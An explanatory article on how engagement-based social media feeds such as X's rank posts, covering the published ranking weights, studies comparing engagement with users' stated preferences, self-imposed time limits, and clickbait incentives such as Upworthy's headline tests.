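# Harms of algorithmic feeds and user control over what they show

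## How a feed chooses what to show

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter). Early platforms mostly used a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The large platforms have since moved to feeds ordered by software that learns from users' behaviour (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, 2026). The usual method is engagement-based ranking, which shows each user first the posts the software predicts they will engage with most. Engagement means any recorded action on a post, such as clicking, watching, liking, replying or sharing.

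Critics blame this ranking method for spreading clickbait, misinformation and political hostility. They have proposed remedies ranging from new ranking goals to laws that require platforms to offer a choice of feed. Whether the critics are right, and whether their remedies would work, depends on the details of how the ranking system operates. A good part of X's system is public.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

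When someone opens "For You", the default feed on X, the software first gathers candidate posts. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts that fit the user's past behaviour. According to X, both kinds go into one pool, which a single model ranks. The pool holds a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026. Before ranking, the software removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing muted words, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on the same release.

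The model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, or follow its author. Several predictions cover actions that signal displeasure, such as muting the author or reporting the post. A few are quantities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that the company sets for that action, and adds up the results:

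**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions**

The post with the highest score goes first. The probabilities differ from user to user, but the weights are mostly the same for everyone, so a company can change every feed on the platform by editing one weight.

Changing the weight of a reply can change which post a user sees first. Suppose the pool for one user contains a friend's photo and an insult aimed at the other political party. The model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for the photo, and a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply for the insult. If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, the insult scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, and the photo goes first. If the weight of a reply is raised to 10, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, the insult scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, and the insult goes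 first.

The order reverses once a reply counts for more than one and a half likes. If a company decides that conversation is valuable, as Facebook did in its 2018 ranking change, and people reply to insults, this can happen without anyone at the company wanting insults in the feed.

X then adjusts the summed scores. Its model scores each post without regard to the others in the pool, so one busy author could fill the screen. To prevent this, the software multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, that of the third by 0.4375, and so on down to a floor of 0.25. It also multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from unfollowed accounts and for replies and reposts from followed ones. It can raise one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. A further step reduces the number of similar posts.

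After ranking, a separate system checks whether each post may appear. It can allow the post, put a warning in front of it or drop it, and its rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X selects 50 posts and displays 35, so this check can remove some without leaving the feed short. Placing advertisements can then change the order again.

### What the published weights reveal

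Twitter released part of its ranking code in 2023, the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Social Media Today listed the weights at the time as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. One predicted reply therefore counted as much as 27 predicted likes. These figures are out of date, though people still quote them as current.

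X started a new series of releases on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) records. The early ones contained mostly a demonstration version of the model, by Antipov's account. On 13 August the company added the weights it was actually using:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
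| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Following an external link | 0.2 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weight for reports multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of people who already have. Many readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, so X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight the prediction would never affect the order. Likewise, copying a link has a weight of 20 but isn't the main thing that moves posts up, because people seldom do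 it.

The August weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, have the same ratio as those in the example, so the insult still ranks above the photo, 0.27 to 0.10. But the code raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when the post is original and its author and the user follow each other. The photo then scores 0.25. If the insult comes from an account the user doesn't follow, the discount multiplies its score by 0.75, to about 0.20, and the photo ranks first. If the user follows that account, the insult stays at 0.27 and ranks narrowly above the photo.

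X made this exception on purpose. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts made to provoke anger. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) includes his comment, which says a "15x boost" for friends' posts cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to a base of 5, a fourfold increase, so "15x" seems to be loose wording. Outsiders can't check the claimed reduction in ragebait from the code.

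The weights keep changing, and Peter Mick tracks them in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reading each release with the help of an AI model. Only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts, and by early December 2026 the penalty for "not interested" had fallen from about 86 likes to about 79. Its weight had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps, but the weight of a like had grown proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708.

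Mick also found that X now checks for labels on posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, predicted replies don't count towards the score of a post with the reply-fishing label. The public code doesn't include the last switch that would put this into effect, but Mick guesses it's on.

X may next change how it uses viewing time. In August, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

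### What remains undisclosed

The 2023 release of Twitter's algorithm lacked the trained models, key parameters and the data, as New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* X's August 2026 release went much further and included the code that trains the model, but the most important gap is that it used synthetic data in place of real users' behaviour. An outsider can now work out what score a post would get from a given set of probabilities, but can't find out which posts get high probabilities for a given person, because those probabilities come from records that only X holds.

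X also varies some settings between groups of users to test changes, so even the published numbers don't describe everyone's feed. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions how much a partial release can clarify when the role of Grok, the AI model behind the ranker, is uncertain.

A public repository doesn't prove that the company runs the same code on its servers. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to compare the two, as reported in TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

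Other companies' systems seem to work similarly. Press reports in December 2021 described TikTok's ranker as predicting how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The exact weights given here are X's alone and can't be assumed to apply to Instagram or YouTube.

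### Why companies rank this way

Platforms choose between ranking systems by showing each version to a different random group of users and comparing how long people stay and how many come back. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own tests, the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform relative to the chronological feed. Platforms sell advertising, and people who stay longer see more advertisements.

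Researchers with no ties to X have found the same tendency, though it was modest. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those kept on the chronological feed. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one reduced engagement by a smaller amount, and that drop could have been due to chance.

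A test of this kind measures revealed preference, which is what people's behaviour suggests they want. It does not measure whether they would ask for those posts.

Ranking does solve a problem for users, however. Suppose someone follows 400 accounts that each post three times a day, for a total of 1,200 posts. If they have time to read 100, a chronological feed shows them only the newest 8% or so, and in the evening they would miss the news their sister posted that morning. The accounts that post most often also take up the most space. A ranked feed can move the sister's post up, show less from an account that has already posted eight times that day, and add a good post from an account the person doesn't follow.

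About three quarters of the participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were using the ranked feed when they joined. Some may have been using it because it was the default, which many people never change, rather than because they preferred it.

### Amplification depends on the comparison

Much of the argument about feeds concerns amplification, which is how much more often a kind of post appears in a ranked feed than in a specified comparison feed. The simplest measure is a ratio. If 12 of every 100 posts in the ranked feed are political insults, and 8 of every 100 in the chronological feed are, the ranker amplifies insults by a factor of 1.5.

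The figure means little unless we know which feed was used for comparison. Suppose the same user picked the posts they wanted, and 15 in every 100 were insults. Compared with that selection, the unchanged ranked feed has an amplification of 0.8, meaning the ranker reduces the share of insults.

The chronological feed is the usual comparison, partly because platforms used to work that way and partly because X still offers it. Unlike a count of how many angry posts do well, this comparison separates the ranker's effect from users' own decisions about whom to follow. Milli and colleagues warn that it is not enough, because a user may prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to say so, in which case the ranking benefits them. The researchers therefore built a third feed from the tweets each participant said they valued, and compared all three.

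There is a second difficulty, which I suspect most readers of these studies overlook.

The ranker affects even a long-standing user's chronological feed, because it has influenced whom that user follows. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 11.7% of the people moved onto the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 7 percentage points. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off made no detectable difference to whom they followed, and they kept the accounts they had picked up. A chronological feed can therefore reflect years of recommendations, and a study that uses it as the baseline will tend to understate the ranker's cumulative effect.

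### How researchers study feeds

Milli and colleagues audited the content of Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023 with 806 American users. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from. This method gives a clean comparison of the two feeds' content and of people's immediate reactions to it, but it can't measure whether months of such content change anyone.

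To measure lasting effects, researchers run randomised field experiments, which assign people by chance to different feeds in their ordinary lives and survey them afterwards. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which 4,965 people completed, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers compared everyone by assigned feed, including those who strayed, because dropping them would have undone the randomisation. The results therefore somewhat understate the effect of actually using one feed or the other. Switching feeds also changes many things at once, including the order of posts, the posts from strangers and the share of news, so the experiment alone can't identify which change caused an effect.

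In a browser-extension experiment, the extension alters the feed as well as recording it, usually by reranking, which means changing the order of posts the platform has already selected. Researchers can move one kind of post up or down and leave the rest alone, without the company's permission. But they can only reorder what the platform delivers, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so they can't show a post the platform never selected. These extensions also tend to run on desktop computers and attract few volunteers. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, only 599 participants, about one in eight, ran one at the end.

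These studies report many of their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to above 58% of it. However, the spread used differs between studies. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger, measured against the spread of ratings in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD on an index of how people used X. The first effect is therefore not necessarily three times as important as the second.

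Researchers commonly measure political hostility with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between a person's rating of their own party and their rating of the other. Someone who rates their own party at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50, as does someone who rates them at 60 and 10. The two ratings are worth reading separately because the second person feels much colder towards the other party, and the gap doesn't show this.

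## What people engage with and what they say they want

People's stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked, can differ from their revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. For example, someone might say in a survey that they would like more science in their feed, then spend the evening on celebrity gossip.

Economists usually trust what people do over what they say they want. Milli and colleagues note that survey answers may fail to predict behaviour, and that people may adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. Engagement-based ranking also relies on behaviour, treating watching, liking or replying to a post as a sign that the user wants more like it.

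Companies defend their feeds on these grounds. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, argued in *You and the Algorithm* (2021) that users' own choices help shape what they see. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company Meta, went further in February 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit brought by a young woman who said social media had addicted her. He said people use a service more when they find it useful, Education Week (2026) reported. After her lawyer showed jurors internal projections of daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal.

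The defence amounts to a short argument:

1. People engage with what they value.
2. The ranker predicts what each person will engage with and shows it first.
3. So the feed gives people what they value.

According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said in a deposition for another case that time spent had been a major goal, but that Meta has focused on other metrics for most of the last ten years. If those metrics also record behaviour, the same argument applies to them.

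The premise about prediction is easier to accept, since people did spend more time on Twitter's ranked feed. But the company decides which actions count as "engagement" and how much weight each gets, so a post people argue with can outrank one they like.

The conclusion follows only if people value things more the more they engage with them. People could value everything they engage with and still get a poor feed, if they engaged most with the things they valued least.

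### One user, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a feed that deliberately leaves out greed. The platform in the model is designed only to make its users happy, but it can still go wrong because it judges happiness from behaviour. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

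In the model, each user has a reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user sees one post at a time, and three numbers describe the posts:

- **v** is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested. Each post also costs the user something, because they could be doing something else. Call that cost 1.
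- **q** is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants to continue.
- **p** is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session starts with posts that the reflective self wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of these on average, each with a net value of v − 1. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs 1 and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together:

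**posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)**

The reflective self can see this coming. If the net value would be below zero, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Let v be 1.8 and q be 0.8, so that the user wants five posts and gets a net value of 4 from them. The table shows the effect of making the posts more moreish without changing anything else about them.

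| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform running these tests would see sessions grow from five posts to nine and think it was doing well until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that if only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value.

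Now suppose the platform improves its posts instead, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.875 while p stays at 0. The user views eight posts, the same number as when p was 0.75, but the net value is now 6.4 instead of 1. The two cases look the same in a test that measures only session length.

Engagement can still be a useful guide in this model. If no post is very moreish and all posts are worth roughly the same, ranking by engagement gives users close to the best feed available. Tempting posts can also be valuable, and when value (v) rises with moreishness (p), the increase can leave the user better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive self. For example, someone may watch a long series of instructional videos because nobody showed them a short one that covers the same material.

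A model can't show how often real feeds resemble the bad cases. This one also rests on a philosophical assumption, that only what the reflective self gets should count. The guest did enjoy the crisps, and one could argue that this enjoyment should count too.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If this holds on large platforms, a company that ranks by immediate reactions could be losing users.

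### What Twitter users said about their tweets

The 2023 audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, is the most direct test of whether engagement matches what people say they want. The 806 participants rated tweets from both feeds, saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. If engagement were a good guide, they should have said yes more often to tweets from the ranked feed than to those from the other.

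Participants rated the ranker's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed. The difference was 0.06 SD, enough to lift a tweet from the middle of the chronological feed's ratings to just above 52% of them. But they rated the political tweets the ranker picked 0.18 SD lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed, so the small overall gain presumably came from tweets about other things.

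Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.47 SD angrier across all subjects and 0.75 SD angrier among political tweets alone. Ranked tweets were also 0.24 SD more partisan and contained 0.24 SD more out-group animosity, meaning hostility towards the opposing political side. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and 0.08 SD better about their own. Sadness and anxiety rose by a little over 0.2 SD each.

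Readers of the ranked feed felt slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. This surprised the researchers, who had expected them to feel happier and less angry because platforms keep the designs that bring people back. Readers' politics could have biased their judgements of the tweets, so the researchers also had GPT-4, an AI model, label the tweets. Its labels showed the same pattern.

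Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed built from stated preferences. For each person, they took the roughly twenty tweets already collected, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. A feed sorted by people's answers is bound to do well on those answers, but this one also had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than the ranked feed, and more happiness.

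The simulated feed was less hostile almost entirely because it showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on readers' own side, but attacks on their opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed. The two feeds had no detectable difference in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more of their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. People may favour their own race by reflex and correct for it when they stop to think, whereas they may endorse favouring their own party.

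However, the pool held only twenty tweets, and the engagement ranker had chosen about half of them. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had included any. A variant of the ranking gives this idea some support. When the researchers broke ties by ranking tweets with out-group animosity lower, hostility fell a lot and readers did not see more of their own side.

The audit also recorded people's reactions at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general (53% were under 35, against 33% in a national survey). The platform has since rebuilt its ranker. Even so, I find the split between political and other tweets hard to explain if engagement simply measures what people want.

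### Replies from people who disagree

The audit couldn't establish why a ranker would select political posts that people say they don't want. One possible reason is that people reply to posts they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users and asked how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from both of X's feeds, and an AI model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then looked only at posts from accounts a person followed and worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

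This gave them several rankings of the same 19 values, which they compared with each person's own ranking. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| In posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| In posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
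| In posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| In posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Users from both parties followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with a correlation of about 0.30. From those accounts' posts, the ranker tended to pick ones that fitted the users' values less well, with an average correlation of −0.15. This correlation is weak, but the platforms' defence implies a positive one. The ranker favoured posts expressing obedience to rules, security and tradition over posts expressing care for others.

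Replies were the exception among the users' own actions. They made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the weights published in 2023 were far higher for a predicted reply than for a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a Democrat sees a post that offends their values and replies to object. The ranker then predicts that this person will reply to similar posts and shows them more, which leads to more replies.

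Stanford's own account of the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the results when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Replies were the exception, and on average only among Democrats.

The researchers acknowledge that the loop remains a hypothesis. They observed what people replied to and what X amplified, but did not test whether the replies caused the amplification. Their engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the evidence about replying rests on about 65 of them. The same data also support another explanation, because posts that were popular across X as a whole fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranker that learned from everyone's behaviour could therefore have given Democrats a worse match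 even if they had never replied to anything.

A replication found the same gap between the parties, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. So the claim that X works against its users' values is better supported for Democrats than for users in general. X has also changed how it weights replies since 2024.

People's values also don't always match what they want in a feed. Someone who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are saying, so a post that conflicts with a person's values doesn't necessarily mean they would rather not have seen it. The Twitter audit is stronger evidence of what people want because participants answered questions about the tweets themselves. But when people could choose how much weight to give each value, the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones, according to experiments with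 141 and 250 participants reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025).

### Time limits that people set for themselves

Zuckerberg used time spent as a proxy for what people want, and the best evidence against that proxy comes from people's behavior. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

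The app let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each of these. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit on the spot. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

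Someone who gives up money for a lock on Instagram also reveals a preference, for using Instagram less than they otherwise would. Their behaviour at one moment contradicts their behaviour at another, so trusting behaviour over words doesn't settle which behaviour to believe.

The researchers also offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The participants' daily use of the apps fell by 56 minutes during those weeks. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using an app today therefore makes people use it more later. Some of the engagement a ranker is trained on may be habit that earlier feeds helped to form.

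Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the measured 22-minute effect of the limits because, in the model, each day's overuse strengthens the next day's habit. The 48-minute estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and habits.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress in *Digital addiction*, a policy paper on the same experiment, that people differ a great deal. They estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Most participants felt their phone made their life better.

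People can overuse social media and still benefit from it. The researchers put the loss from self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of users' gains from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The people paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. The experiment found no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

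The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became dominant in many feeds, and people set their limits with step-by-step guidance in the surveys. More important here, it measured the total time people spent in each app. It doesn't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking, since people might also scroll through a chronological feed for longer than they meant to.

Allcott and colleagues propose a useful distinction between addictive features, which people use in the moment but would choose in advance not to have, and merely engaging ones, which they would also choose in advance. Both kinds raise the time people spend. In March 2026, the jury in the case where Zuckerberg had testified found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million. But little research has yet sorted individual features into one group or the other.

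### How the platforms could answer

A defender of engagement-based ranking could argue that survey answers are aspirational, and that people may ask for calm analysis for the same reason they say they want to eat more vegetables. Participants in the Twitter audit didn't know which feed a tweet came from, so they couldn't favour one feed on principle. But they could have marked down angry tweets to seem reasonable, which would have lowered the ranked feed's ratings because it had more of them.

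I doubt that people's wish to look high-minded explains much of the result, because the feed built from their answers kept the attacks on their opponents. The time limits are even stronger evidence that people meant what they said, because they lived with those limits for weeks.

People may also value arguing. A nurse who replies to every false post about vaccines might be angry each time and still think it the most worthwhile thing they do online. Counting those replies as a failure of self-control would be mistaken and condescending. Epstein and colleagues didn't ask people why they replied, so their data can't distinguish the nurse from someone who replies and then regrets opening the app. This ambiguity also weakens the case for engagement-based ranking, because it makes a reply poor evidence that the person wants more posts like that one.

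In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who chooses to return to a feed expects to be no worse off than if they stayed away. But the user with a net value of 1 in the table returns just as the user with a net value of 4 does, so a much better feed could still be possible even when users keep coming back.

Allcott and colleagues describe research by Bursztyn and colleagues on a collective trap, in which people stay on a platform because everyone else is there and they would miss out if they left. Some of these users would prefer that the platform didn't exist, so their choice to return is weak evidence that they are glad it does.

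### Asking for less politics and replying to all of it

Suppose a user, Dana, has asked for less politics but replies to every political post she sees. X's ranker gives her a 90% chance of replying to a political post and a 5% chance of pressing "not interested". With the August 2026 weights of 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested", the post scores 4.5 − 2.16 = 2.34 before other adjustments, compared with 0.25 for the friend's photo in the earlier example. If Dana made her request once, in a settings menu, it affects her feed only if the company has built something that applies it.

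Dana's request for fewer political posts may not conflict with her replies to them. The replies show what she does once a political post is in front of her. Someone who answers every call from the office can sincerely want the office to call less, and always picking up is no evidence against that. Reading Dana's replies as what she really wants, or as lapses from it, assumes that her words and her behaviour conflict.

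For that reason I would give more weight to her request. It is about the mix of posts in her feed, which the ranker controls, and a mistake is easy to undo because she can still search for politics or change her mind. A platform could also test the request by showing her fewer political posts for a month and then asking her again. If she had gone looking for politics in the meantime, that would suggest her replies were the better guide. If she hadn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a month with less politics might have changed her habits as well as giving her what she wanted.

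## Clickbait and the incentives of people who post

People who want an audience write posts that they expect a feed's algorithm to rank highly. The most familiar result is clickbait, which is a headline, thumbnail or opening that gets clicks by promising more than the content delivers or by withholding the main point.

People also use the word for headlines they simply dislike, and for tactics that work in other ways. Here are five invented posts about one event, a city council's decision to close a swimming pool:

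| Post | Type | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|
| "Council votes to close Elm Street pool in September" | Good headline | A click from people who care about the pool |
| "You won't believe what the council just took from our kids" | Clickbait | A click from anyone |
| "Heartless council kills off beloved pool" | Sensationalism | A click from anyone with feelings about councils |
| "LIKE if you learned to swim at Elm Street!" | Engagement bait | A like |
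| "Good. Teach your own kids to swim" | Ragebait | An angry reply |

The sensational post lays the emotion on thick, but readers still learn what happened and can decide whether to read more.

Engagement bait is a post that explicitly asks people to react to it or share it. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017), in which the company announced that it would demote such posts, gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Snopes (2017) describes other varieties, including using Facebook's reaction buttons as a poll and offering a prize for sharing. Facebook exempted posts from people who were asking for advice, raising money for a cause or looking for a missing child, so wording alone doesn't determine whether a post is bait.

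Ragebait often hides nothing. The reader gets the whole insult at once, and a check for broken promises won't catch it.

The line between clickbait and a good headline is hard to draw. "Council votes to close one of the city's two public pools" is accurate but leaves out which pool. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) describes the two questions Facebook used to classify headlines. The first is whether the headline withholds information that readers need to understand what the article is about, as in "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" The second is whether it exaggerates enough to mislead. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" does, because the article says only that eating too many apples a day is bad.

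The pool headline passes both. But for a family that swims at Elm Street, the name of the pool is the point of the story, and the writer had room for it. The headline is mild clickbait to them but a good headline to someone in another city, who knows enough to skip the article. A more useful standard seems to be whether most readers can tell from the headline if they want to read on. In a Facebook survey described by El-Arini and Tang (2014) in *News Feed FYI*, people preferred headlines of that kind 80% of the time.

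### The click comes before the reading

Clickbait works through the curiosity gap, the difference between what a reader knows and what a headline makes them want to know. Parents who read the clickbait post about the pool learn that their children have lost something, but not what. Clicking takes a second and answers the question, so even a reader who expects little may click.

Suppose 1,000 people see the plain headline about the pool and another 1,000 see the clickbait. Twenty click on the plain one, and 16 of them are glad they did. Fifty click on the clickbait, and 10 are glad. A ranker that counts clicks includes the 40 readers the clickbait let down, so it puts the clickbait first, 50 to 20, although the plain headline pleased more people.

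Readers click before they know whether an article is any good, so even an accurate count of clicks can't include their disappointment. El-Arini and Tang wrote that posts with clickbait headlines got many clicks on Facebook, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. Disappointed readers may click less in future, but the next tempting headline may come from a page they have never seen.

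### What Upworthy's headline tests found

Publishers can learn what gets clicks without help from a platform. Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012, grew very quickly by testing headlines on its readers. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed visitors different headlines at random and counted the clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials from January 2013 to April 2015. The trials covered about 105,000 headline variations, which visitors saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. Many trials had varied only the picture, so the main analysis used the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same story, with 53,699 headlines in total.

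The researchers counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 times people saw the headline.

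The 2.3% gain from negative words is small compared with the difference between whole headlines. One story had a click rate of 0.92% with a headline inviting readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, and 0.21% with one asking supporters of the troops to give up twelve minutes. An editor who tests several headlines and keeps the winner can gain far more than 2.3% without any theory about negative words.

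Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so a headline with more negative words could also have differed in some other way that attracted clicks. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, and got similar results when they used other dictionaries to identify negative words. Headlines with more negative words got more clicks even though Upworthy advertised itself as a source of positive news.

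Among negative emotions, words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with fear lowered them, and words associated with anger had no detectable effect. The researchers had predicted that all three would raise clicks. In exploratory tests, headlines with words suggesting outrage did get more clicks. The researchers suggest that clicking differs from sharing because clicks are private, while people share partly to show others where they stand. If they are right, a ranker that counts clicks would encourage different kinds of bad post from one that counts shares or replies.

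Stories published later in the site's life also had lower click rates, possibly because readers had grown wary of the style. The trials can't confirm this, since they recorded clicks and not readers' opinions of the articles.

### New measures and what they rewarded

YouTube used to recommend videos based on how many views they got. In 2012 it said this had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as its example. It switched to ranking by watch time, first for suggested videos and later for search. It reported "less clicking, more watching" in its own tests of the search change.

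Ranking videos by watch time deals with clickbait that disappoints viewers, because a video that people abandon after five seconds gets almost no watch time. But it also rewards padding. Suppose one video explains how to unblock a sink in 40 seconds and another gives the same answer after eight minutes of preamble. A view of either one counts the same if videos are ranked by views. If they are ranked by watch time and viewers sit through both, the second gets thirteen times as much credit, so plumbers who want an audience will learn to pad their videos.

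According to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside YouTube complained that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then the company was working on another measure, "quality watch time", but had not decided how it would work.

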